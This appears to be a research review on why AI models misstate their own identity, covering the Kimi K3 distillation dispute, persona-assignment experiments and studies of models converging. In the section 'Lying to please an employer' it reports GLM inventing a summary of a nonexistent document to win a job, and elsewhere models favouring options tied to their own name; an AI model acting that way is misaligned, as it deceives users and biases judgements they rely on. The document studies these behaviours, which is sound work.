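The filter can also miss hidden text. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked models for today's date, which a model can't determine unless it is supplied. Five models gave the correct date, although their providers had billed for only 11 or 12 tokens, about the length of the question. The date must have reached them in some way that the token count doesn't show. By contrast, a single-line question to Grok 4.7 was billed at 1,247 tokens, about a hundred times as many as the same question to GPT-4o.

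A provider might even serve a different model from the one it advertises. Parikh tested for this by asking for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models agree on many of these, but each has some unusual favourites that it repeats. Parikh first recorded how often each known model gave each answer. An unidentified model's answers can then be compared with each record in turn. For each of those answers, let $k$ be the number of times the known model gave the same one, $N$ the number of times it was asked that question, and $V$ the number of different answers from all models, plus one. The known model's score is

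$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{answers}} \log \frac{k + 0.1}{N + 0.1\,V}$$

and the known model with the highest score is the best match. Suppose that one model said "petrichor" six times out of eight and another never did, and that $V$ is 20. A single "petrichor" then has an estimated probability of 6.1/10 under the first model and 0.1/10 under the second, so it favours the first by a factor of 61. With 40 answers, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases.

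Parikh applied this to 96 combinations of an open model and a provider, and 92 matched the advertised model. In one of the others, the provider sold Gemma 4, a Google model, as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The model called itself Gemma 4, so a survey would have recorded its correct answer as a Llama model claiming to be Google's. Two of the remaining cases were unresolved, and one might have been the right model with its reasoning turned off. Substitution therefore does cause errors, but apparently rarely, and it can't explain why all three Kimi K2 models name Claude.

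Honest providers can still produce different results. The August survey compared two Claude models across several providers. OpenRouter, Amazon and Anthropic's own service had about the same rates of wrong names. On Google's cloud service, Opus 4.8 gave significantly more wrong names, while Sonnet 4.6 gave slightly fewer, a difference that could be chance. The survey doesn't identify the cause.

A model's answer also depends on how the question is phrased. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, StepFun's Step3 named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on the wording. *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* cites work by Greenblatt on Kimi K3 in which most of the claims to be Claude came from a single phrasing. A survey with eight questions could easily include or miss such a phrasing, which would change the rate it reports for that model.

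Most surveys use a single question. The March survey continued a few conversations by telling the model its real name. Qwen3.5 Plus, which had claimed to come from Google, corrected itself at once. Kimi K2.5 responded sceptically in one run, but in another said that it couldn't inspect its weights to check. A single-turn survey would count both models as mismatches, although Qwen gave up the wrong name much more easily. Krishna and Jain's high score for the same Qwen model, 74%, suggests that its stated identity was easy to change in either direction.

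### Whether "confusion" is the right word

Researchers define identity confusion differently. The 2024 study included models that got only their version wrong, as when GPT-4 called itself GPT-3, while Zheng and colleagues counted only models that named the wrong developer. The broader definition gives a higher count for the same set of models.

*Some models don't identify with their official name* objects to the term and warns that applying it to every case "likely sets a bad precedent". It argues that a model's identity may not be the same as its weights. If a character can move to another model and remain recognizably the same, that model may be right to use the character's name. The later 190-model survey treats a character's dependence on particular weights as a matter of degree. Some characters that emerged in conversations with GPT-4o seem to depend little on the model that runs them,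 while the character of Claude 3 Opus seems closely tied to its own weights.

In practice, though, someone who asks a product who made it usually wants to know which company is responsible for it, and that doesn't depend on the model's character. The Spark user needed iFlytek's documentation and got a link to OpenAI's. In the 2024 study's survey of users, wrong identities reduced trust more than logical errors or inconsistent answers did, and over 49% of participants said they were disappointed in the developers.

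"Mismatch" avoids the dispute because it means only that two names differ. The objection is strongest when a model shares the other model's behaviour as well as its name. Zhong's Qwen student didn't do so on political questions, where it called itself Claude but kept the opinions Alibaba had given it. Perceptron Mk1 calls itself by a dozen names and can't behave like all of those models, so "confusion" seems a fair description in its case.

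## Three models examined closely: DeepSeek V3, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3

The surveys count cases where a model gives the wrong name for itself, but they don't explain any particular case. Users and researchers have looked more closely at three Chinese models: DeepSeek V3, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, and users soon noticed that it often called itself ChatGPT. In one widely shared test, it did so in five of eight answers and called itself DeepSeek in the other three. When people asked how to use DeepSeek's API, it sometimes gave instructions for OpenAI's.

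Some observers thought that DeepSeek had deliberately trained V3 on ChatGPT's answers. Others pointed out that by 2024 the web was full of ChatGPT's text, so a developer could pick it up by accident. DeepSeek later said that its web data contained answers from OpenAI's models, which supports the second explanation but doesn't exclude the first. V3 calling itself ChatGPT is little help in deciding, since a model that had learned about assistants from the web would also use that name by default.

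*Some models don’t identify with their official name* found the same habit in a later version, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, which had the highest rate of wrong names of any model tested. In one example, its reasoning begins with the question of how it should respond "As ChatGPT".

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model. The Information reported that it topped a coding leaderboard run by Arena, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models improve simply by learning from American ones.

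Users soon reported that K3 sometimes called itself Claude. One user, quoted by thezvi in *On Kimi K3*, said this happened about one time in ten. The same user compared K3's raw text statistically with that of other models and found the result suspicious. Another thought K3's reasoning followed Claude's pattern, for instance by ending with decisions about formatting.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. He presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, as Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. He also alleged that Moonshot AI had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House*, but that has no bearing on which model was K3's teacher.

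Several AI experts objected the next day, calling the accusation "political" and "reckless" and arguing that a model's outputs aren't copyrighted (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The copyright argument concerns whether distillation is theft, so it would apply even if Moonshot AI had done everything Kratsios described. Randy Xian, a Moonshot AI employee, disputed the facts. Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Xian joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

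China's government also rejected the accusation and said the country's AI companies had made their progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

### Was there enough time?

The number of days between the releases of Fable and K3 is unclear. In ignacyr's *being second best in the agi race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot AI's reply gives the gap as 37 days. The Information dates K3's release to Thursday 16 July, which would put Fable's on 9 June. The count is probably unclear because Fable came out twice. The US government made Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July. If so, Moonshot AI could have used Fable for a few days in June and about two weeks in July.

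That is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch. K3's training data also reportedly ends in early 2026, so Fable can't have contributed to most of its pre-training. But a developer can add a teacher's answers in post-training, and a small number can have visible effects. In *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, training on 1,000 answers changed the name OLMo gives itself in only 16 updates.

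A change in what a model calls itself is a much smaller effect than a gain in ability, though. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, natolambert explains that distillation matters most in an early stage of post-training, when the developer trains the model on about a million prompts with good answers. The developer then has to produce and filter more data, and improve the model with a lot of reinforcement learning. On this account, Fable came too late to have much effect on K3 or GLM 5.2, although it could help their successors.

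The same post attributes the model's claims to be Claude to that early stage, because next-token training picks up groups of words that recur in the teacher's text. It also notes that the teams behind OpenThoughts and OLMo have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. If that holds for very large students, the newest Claude may not have been the best teacher for Moonshot AI to use.

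thezvi disagrees about the timing and thinks much of the distillation likely came from Fable. Both writers agree that distillation explains only part of K3's ability. Gavin Leech, quoted in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains came from Claude. He attributed only 3 of those 15 points to imitating Claude's outputs, and the rest to having leading models grade K3's training data or select the best of its answers, which needn't pass on a teacher's style or name. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that a teacher's text might explain little of a model's success even if the model was trained on it.

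All of this concerns only Fable. An older Claude model could have taught K3 without any timing problem, and most of the evidence about what K3 calls itself doesn't distinguish between Claude models.

### Greenblatt's probes

At about the same time, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked K3 a series of questions about its identity. He asked a Qwen model and a GPT model the same questions as controls. Neither claimed to be Claude in 48 answers, so the questions don't make every model say "Claude".

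The controls have limits. A model that calls itself Claude 5% of the time would still have about a 9% chance of never doing so in 48 answers. More importantly, the comparison can't separate the effect of training on Claude's answers from other differences between K3 and the two controls, such as their web training text. The ideal control would be a second K3 trained without any Claude text, which only Moonshot AI could produce.

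Most of K3's claims to be Claude came from one phrasing of the question, so an overall rate means little. Different phrasings could also explain why people reported such different rates.

When Greenblatt wrote the opening words of K3's answer and let the model continue, K3 sometimes produced the full technical identifiers of Claude versions, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". The Claude models never produced such identifiers when describing themselves.

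These identifiers are weaker evidence of distillation than they first appear, although Greenblatt did conclude that K3 had learned from Claude. If Claude never gives them, K3 can't have learned them by copying Claude's self-introductions. They must have come from text around Claude's answers or about Claude. They could have come from a collection of Claude's answers in which each is stored with the version that wrote it, or from public code, because programmers type such identifiers in software that uses Claude. The example identifier ends in the date 1 November 2025, which is early enough for it to have appeared in K3's pre-training data.

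The identifiers help rule out the possibility that Moonshot AI forwarded these questions to Claude. Claude wouldn't have given those identifiers, so K3 or some other model must have written the answers.

Greenblatt also found that K3 phrased its values like Claude but reasoned in a style closer to that of OpenAI's reasoning models. When its reasoning mentioned a company that it shouldn't name as its creator, the company was OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic. This suggests that Moonshot AI trained K3 mainly to avoid calling itself ChatGPT, which would leave "Claude" as the next most likely name.

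### Giving seven models another name

The persona study, also from July 2026, tested what else changes when a one-line prompt such as "You are Claude" gives a model another name. It covered GLM 5.2, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A model that had learned Claude as a whole character should behave like Claude when given the name, while one that had learned only a label should behave as before.

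Without any system prompt, K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs on 17 July and Kimi in the other 6. No other model gave a wrong name when asked directly. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

When the researchers repeated the question on 20 July, K3 called itself Kimi all ten times. It also never called itself Claude in 40 answers across four of the conditions they retested. If the error rate had stayed at 40%, the chance of ten correct answers in a row would have been only 0.6%. The researchers suspect that Moonshot AI changed how it served the model. Adding a hidden instruction or no longer forwarding requests would be enough to explain the difference. Someone who first tested K3 a few days after its launch could therefore have concluded that it identified itself correctly.

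K3 also reacted oddly to assigned names. The other six models accepted "You are Kimi" every time. But K3, which had called itself Claude without any prompting, accepted "You are Claude" in only five of ten runs. Perhaps Moonshot AI trained it to resist other names suggested in a prompt, but didn't remove whatever made it call itself Claude unprompted.

Behaviour changed most in answers about China. The researchers asked each model about six politically sensitive topics, 48 times in total under each name. GLM gave uncensored answers 17% of the time by default and 85% when told that it was Claude. GLM could therefore already produce this information, and the name affected whether it did.

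But the effect wasn't specific to Claude. When the prompt described GLM's developer only as a Western company, 62% to 81% of its answers were uncensored, compared with 27% when the prompt placed the developer in Beijing. GLM apparently uses the name as a clue to which country's rules apply. A model could learn from ordinary web text that Western assistants discuss Tiananmen Square, without training on any of their answers.

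The other two Chinese models didn't change. Qwen gave no uncensored answers under any name. A filter in Moonshot AI's service blocked 40 of the 48 questions before they reached K3, and K3 answered the remaining eight with the official Chinese position. That leaves very little evidence about K3 itself.

### Lying to please an employer

The researchers then tested deception with five scenarios in which a lie would bring a reward. In one, a hiring manager asks whether the model has finished summarizing a nonexistent 50-page document and adds that only candidates who say yes will get the job. With no system prompt, GLM invented a summary and mentioned the job as a reason. When told it was Claude, it refused to lie.

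Across all five situations, GLM lied 63% to 69% of the time by default and 22% of the time when told it was Claude. It lied 20% to 40% of the time when told it was ChatGPT, GLM or just a helpful assistant, and 43% of the time when the system prompt gave only the date. The name Claude had no detectable advantage over any other assistant identity, and much of the improvement came from having a system prompt at all. The lower rate under Claude's name therefore does not show that GLM inherited Claude's honesty.

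Without the date-only prompt and the other names, this experiment would have seemed to show that GLM had a more honest Claude persona. Assigning a name also adds a prompt, so a test with only one name can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the prompt. Unlike GLM, Llama lied more often when given the name Claude (87%, up from 74%), and so did Gemma (97%, up from 87%), perhaps because they treated the prompt as a request to role-play.

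K3 almost never lied, whether it was given no prompt (1%), its own name (0%) or Claude's (1%). Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were also near zero, so K3's honesty resembles GPT-5.2's as much as Claude's. K3 also lied so rarely without a prompt that a name could hardly make it more honest. It always reasoned before answering, because its service doesn't let users turn reasoning off, but that probably doesn't explain why it lied less than GLM, which still lied often with reasoning on.

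### Sounding like Claude

The leading models are easier to tell apart by style than by honesty. The table shows the percentage of answers to the deception questions that contained each of four stylistic features. The first is a promise of honesty, such as "I want to be direct with you".

| Model | Promise of honesty | "genuinely" | "I appreciate" | Em dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 92% | 1% | 0% |
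| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 92% |
| GLM, default | 12% | 28% | 11% | 54% |
| GLM as Claude | 42% | 69% | 61% | 93% |
| Kimi K3, default | 11% | 56% | 21% | 95% |
| Kimi K3 as Claude | 11% | 48% | 23% | 92% |

When answering as Claude, GLM promised honesty more than three times as often as before. Its use of "I appreciate" rose from 11% to 61%, and its use of em dashes from 54% to 93%, but Sonnet almost never used either here. The researchers describe this as a stereotype of how Claude talks. GLM may have learned it from older Claude models, from people's descriptions and parodies of Claude, or both.

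K3's style hardly changed with the name. It used the promise of honesty about an eighth as often as Sonnet, and its use of em dashes matched GPT-5.2's. The researchers conclude that GLM has a separate Claude character that a prompt can bring out, whereas any Claude text has merged into K3's single character.

This is a fair description of the results for GLM, but it is less secure for K3. K3 took the name Claude only half the time, its political answers were mostly blocked, and its rate of lying couldn't fall much further, so only the style test could easily have revealed a hidden Claude. The researchers also chose the four features by hand and call this part exploratory. They compared K3 with a Sonnet model, but most of the requests that Moonshot AI allegedly forwarded went to the larger Opus models, which may write differently.

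K3 also matched Sonnet on seven of eight personality measures, but GLM matched Sonnet almost as well, so the measures seem to reflect traits of well-behaved assistants in general.

### Does a model favour whoever it takes itself to be?

A name can affect a model's preferences as well as its manner. In the first experiment in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, the model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, and had to put one of the names next to each word. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o favoured itself over Gemini in 98% of its choices and over Claude in 90%. Through OpenAI's API, without a system prompt giving the model's name, the figures were 53% and 51%, close to chance.

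When the researchers then told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, its preference for GPT returned. When they told it that it was Gemini, it chose GPT only 0.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly reversed its preferences in the same way, although it was nearly neutral when told that it was ChatGPT. The effect also appeared with an invented model called Kingo, so it didn't depend on training data about the name.

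To test whether the name simply brought good words to mind, the researchers used the prompt "You are not ChatGPT", which contains the same name. It didn't produce the same preference. They also told the models to be neutral and unbiased, which barely reduced the preference. They take this as evidence against role-playing, but it is weaker than they suggest, because a model playing ChatGPT could have learned that ChatGPT claims to be neutral and favours itself anyway.

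The preference carried over to practical judgements, though the differences were small. GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave 4.77 to a chatbot powered by GPT and 4.61 to one powered by Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave 4.57 to the GPT chatbot and 5.12 to the Gemini one. Across similar tests, which also covered job candidates and security software, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned name in 20 of 24 comparisons.

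Fame also mattered when the word game used the names of chief executives. Google's Sundar Pichai generally did better than OpenAI's Sam Altman, and Altman better than Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which matches how well known they are. Assigned names shifted these preferences but didn't always reverse them.

These experiments assigned names through a prompt, so they don't establish that a name picked up in training has the same effect. There is one hint of such an effect in K3. Jan Betley, quoted by thezvi, reported that K3, like Claude, gave a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when the question was about investing in Anthropic. K3 could have acquired this preference along with the name, or copied it from Claude's answers. Either way, if a developer used such a model to compare possible teachers, it might rate Claude's answers higher for reasons unrelated to their quality.

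### What a claimed name proves

Bayes' rule shows how much a wrong name should change one's mind. Let $D$ mean that a developer trained its model on Claude's answers, and $C$ that the model calls itself Claude in a test. Then

$$P(D\mid C)=\frac{P(C\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(C\mid D)\,P(D)+P(C\mid \text{not }D)\,P(\text{not }D)}$$

Suppose that we start with a 30% probability of distillation. Suppose also that half of the models trained on Claude's answers call themselves Claude in such a test, and that 20% of other models do. These numbers are invented. The result is

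$$\frac{0.5\times 0.3}{0.5\times 0.3+0.2\times 0.7}=\frac{0.15}{0.29}\approx 52\%$$

So the claim raises the probability from 30% to about 50%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the two rates, here 2.5, which falls if undistilled models become more likely to say "Claude". If developers train their models to deny being ChatGPT and this raises the rate for undistilled models to 35%, the claim raises the probability only to 38%.

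DeepSeek V3 called itself ChatGPT, as many models did without any distillation. If 60% of distilled models and 50% of other models use that name, the same calculation raises the probability of distillation only from 30% to 34%.

A correct name is weak evidence that a model didn't train on Claude's answers. With the original numbers, a model that doesn't call itself Claude still has a 21% chance of having trained on them. After a developer has corrected the name, as Moonshot AI may have done by 20 July, a correct answer provides almost no evidence.

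If K3 outputs "Claude" in response to one phrasing of the question, repeating that prompt a hundred times shows precisely how often it produces the name, but adds hardly any information about where the name came from.

### Better evidence than a name

Style is somewhat better evidence than the name a model gives itself. A developer can correct the name quickly, but style runs through every answer and is harder to remove. However, leading assistants already share many habits, as the comparison with GPT-5.2 showed, which weakens this evidence. Rawat and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem, and an earlier Kimi could serve as the comparison for K3. But the method works poorly without the teacher's full reasoning, which Anthropic doesn't publish for Claude.

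Version identifiers are slightly stronger evidence because they are so specific. A model is unlikely to produce "claude-opus-4-5-20251101" by guessing an assistant's name, so the string must have appeared somewhere in its training data. Showing that it came from a set of Claude's answers would require knowing how often the identifier occurs in public text from the same period, and whether other new models trained on such text also produce it.

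Access logs are the strongest of the four kinds of evidence because they record what the developer collected. In February, Anthropic said it had traced 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot AI by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot AI staff. In September, it said Moonshot AI had forwarded customers' requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and had saved at least some of the answers for training. No evidence from K3's behaviour is nearly this detailed. But outsiders can't check the logs, and the logs cover only the collection of answers, not how much those answers contributed to K3.

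Even if Anthropic's account is accurate, it gives little support to Kratsios's accusation. Anthropic says that the vast majority of the forwarded requests went to Opus models, and that only one case of distillation involved Fable. That case seems to have been Zhipu's unsuccessful attempt to use Fable as a teacher for cybersecurity. Anthropic may have missed or left out some of Moonshot AI's use of Fable. But on the public evidence, it is much more likely that Kimi models learned from Claude than that K3 learned from Fable.

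## Measurements of how alike models have become

Kimi K3 may have learned from Claude, but one case can't show whether AI models in general are becoming more alike. The answer also depends on what researchers compare, because two models can write in different styles and still make the same mistakes, or make different mistakes and still give the same moral advice. Researchers have measured wording and ideas, errors, and values separately, with rather different results.

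### Wording and ideas

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, with sampling settings that allowed a good deal of randomness.

To compare answers, they used an OpenAI program that converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of two answers with vectors $u$ and $v$ is then the cosine of the angle between them:

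$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. When the same model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between pairs of different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so asking a second model often added little more variety than asking the first one again. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with GPT-4o.

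When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to "Write a metaphor about time", nearly all of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or, less often, a weaver. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. The researchers also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight, whereas it would have been one if answers this similar had come only from the same model.

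These scores are hard to judge without knowing how similar people's answers to the same requests would be. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but answers to the same request would tend to score higher because they share a subject. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a more useful comparison by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

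GPT models and some Qwen models tended to be similar even to models from other families. We would expect this of popular teachers, but also of models that give the most typical answer. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and contamination by model-written text as possible causes, but do not determine the cause.

### Errors

Good models agree on most factual questions because they are right, so their mistakes are a better measure of how alike they are. Kim and colleagues took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

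Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two average models from different companies agree 60% of the time when both are wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agree about 74% of the time.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were an extreme case, giving the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Similar training alone can hardly explain the match, but the answers don't show what the connection is.

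Ordinary pairs of models can easily exceed the level of agreement expected from random choice. People who write exam questions try to make the wrong options tempting, so independent models would often pick the same one. Answer keys also contain mistakes, so when two very accurate models give the same "wrong" answer, both may be right.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that corrects for accuracy:

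$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose that two models agree on 90% of a set of four-option questions. If each is right half the time, independent models would agree on only 33%, so $\kappa$ is 0.85. If each is right 90% of the time, independent models would already agree on 81%, and $\kappa$ is 0.46. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, which makes it more sensitive.)

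Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models within each group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. The researchers compared only models from different developers to keep distillation from distorting the result. This rules out distillation within a company, but the comparison would still include any models from different companies that were trained on ChatGPT's answers. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, so something in post-training probably contributes, though it may not be a shared teacher.

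### Values

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models, five American and five Chinese, 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The models chose among actions that each expressed one of ten values, such as security or benevolence, and the researchers counted how often each model chose each value. These profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, compared with −0.79 to 0.98 for pairs of people.

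The real contrast is probably smaller, because most of the models answered 15,000 questions and each person only about 110, so chance affected the people's profiles much more. Two models can also have the same totals even if they chose differently in many individual dilemmas. The models' average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the average person's, so they may have converged on ordinary opinion rather than any teacher's.

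Models differ more on hard cases. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 medical dilemmas in which doctors could defend either choice. They gave the dilemmas to 25 physicians and ran each one ten times on each of 12 models. Each model was very consistent, with the typical model giving the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. But the models differed considerably from one another in how they weighed the patient's wishes, the patient's good, the risk of harm and fairness to others. Most models fell within the physicians' range.

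Two broader comparisons also found differences between companies. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) covers twelve leading models and more than 300,000 scenarios that set one value against another. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses 116 short moral stories and reports that the judgements of a company's larger models were further from the American public's than those of its smaller models.

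Perhaps models agree where most people would accept the same answer, and differ where the developer had to choose. That would fit the retrained Qwen model that called itself Claude but kept its developer's political positions.

### Shared teachers and other explanations

A shared teacher can make students alike. Sun and colleagues trained two base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, and a classifier could then barely tell the models apart. This result doesn't show how much of the likeness among released models comes from teachers, because models could also grow alike for other reasons. Developers pre-train on many of the same web pages and train their assistants towards similar aims, such as being helpful and polite. As models improve at a task, they also give more of the same correct answers.

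Good models agree about facts because factual questions have correct answers, which may also explain why the few questions they still miss are the same ones. This doesn't explain why models use the same river metaphor, since a metaphor has no correct answer.

Similar training aims could explain the similarity between models if reward models, the programs that score answers in reinforcement learning, favour a narrow range of answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of models' answers, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models' scores matched people's ratings less well when people thought the answers were about equally good. If a reward model favours one of several equally good answers, it will push every model trained with it towards that answer.

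*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) examined when in training sameness appears. Fortier, Chen and West gave Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests to OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models saved at different points in post-training. Most of the sameness was present after instruction tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards. Later stages increased it only modestly, and nearly the same set of requests drew the most uniform answers throughout. So reward models can't be the main cause of the sameness in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

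The sameness could still come from either the instruction-tuning examples or the base model. To find out which, Fortier and colleagues trained a Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors were about the five test topics, so they showed the model the form "X is a Y" without suggesting a Y for those topics. For four of the five topics, the model still produced one image clearly more often than any other.

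Next, they added a single metaphor for each topic. If instruction tuning supplies the ideas, the model should learn an unusual image as easily as a common one. The added image appeared in 48% to 92% of answers when it was already the model's most common image for the topic, but in 1% to 12% when it was the sixth most common. The model didn't pick up comparisons with food at all. After training on a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

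Finally, the researchers tested base models without training them further. After "Here is a metaphor about time", the Llama base model produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before that sentence, it chose a river 87% of the time. OLMo 3 and Qwen3 chose a thief 85% and 76% of the time. The assistant-like opening therefore brought out a preference that the base model already had. Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning reveals and amplifies sameness but doesn't introduce it.

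This is good evidence that models can become repetitive without a teacher, but weaker evidence that teachers don't matter, because the training experiments used one small model, one kind of task and very little data. Even in those experiments, five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough for the model to learn it, and a developer who trains on hundreds of thousands of a teacher's answers may include far more copies of the phrases it uses most. Claude also wrote the metaphors for the training experiments, though not for the tests of base models.

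The three base models may also have learned from earlier assistants, since their training text was collected after ChatGPT's release and probably included many assistants' answers. Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 needed less prompting because it had seen more such text. Repeating the test on Pythia, whose pre-training text predates ChatGPT, would help show which clichés came from people and which came from earlier assistants.

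The base models' most common metaphors also overlapped only in part. All three compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but their metaphors for time, nostalgia and hope differed. The experiment therefore does more to explain why one model repeats itself than why different models give similar answers.

### What repeated copying does to variety

When student models' text becomes training data for later students, small losses can add up over several generations, and the models lose variety and eventually quality. Researchers call this model collapse. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) followed the process for ten generations. A model wrote 50,000 passages, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the same base model on them, that copy wrote the next 50,000, and so on.

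Rare expressions disappeared before common ones, and irregular verb forms gave way to regular ones in English, German and Turkish. Some loss is inevitable in any sampling. If a model uses a phrase once in 50,000 passages on average, the chance that the next training set doesn't contain it is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{50{,}000} \approx 37\%$$

This is the same kind of luck that makes traits drift in Egozi and Ram's model.

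Guo and colleagues also found a pattern that luck alone doesn't explain. They measured how consistently the models used similar sentence structures for similar meanings, as in "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student". The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Theories of cultural evolution predict this rise and fall. Learners first make a language more regular, since regular patterns are easier to learn. But if nobody needs the language to convey anything, they keep simplifying it until it loses useful distinctions.

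The structure survived when the researchers kept only the 70% of passages that a larger model scored highest for conveying information, but not when they kept a random 70%. Developers normally filter their data and mix it with human writing, so a chain of unfiltered copies is an extreme case.

Guo and colleagues build on a theorem by Griffiths and Kalish, which shows that a chain of idealized learners ends up reflecting the learners' prior expectations, whatever the first learner is taught. If this roughly holds for language models, repeated copying would gradually erase the first teacher's peculiarities and leave the habits the students already had. Students with similar pre-training would then become alike even if they started with different teachers.

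### Telling models apart

By November 2026, the leading companies' models were still easy to tell apart. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. They showed each text to five models, some of them among the 34, and asked which model had written it, without listing candidates. The table shows how often each of the five named the right developer.

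| Detector | Texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Texts from the other eight developers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

The three best detectors gave similar descriptions of the companies' styles: GPT models hedge and point out gaps in their knowledge, Claude models use dry wit and understated endings, and Gemini models use many adjectives. Smaller habits, such as Claude's spaces around dashes, also helped the detectors.

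This result is compatible with the finding that models share ideas. Two models can both compare time to a river and still punctuate the sentence differently, and a detector needs only a few reliable differences to tell them apart. But the result does rule out the strongest form of homogenization, in which the leading models would be interchangeable.

The newer open-weight models were less distinctive. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by Qwen3.8 Max, two recent MiniMax models and xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT. Desai and colleagues consider these results consistent with reported distillation. Elon Musk has testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and according to a US government advisory, Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5.

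Some of these errors have a simpler explanation. A detector that has never seen a model's writing can't recognize it and may name a famous company instead, much as a model may call itself ChatGPT by default. Desai and colleagues found that this explains most of the cases in which open models' texts were attributed to Claude. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed 88% and 93% of the older Kimi K2's texts to Claude, although they identified few of Claude's characteristic traits in them.

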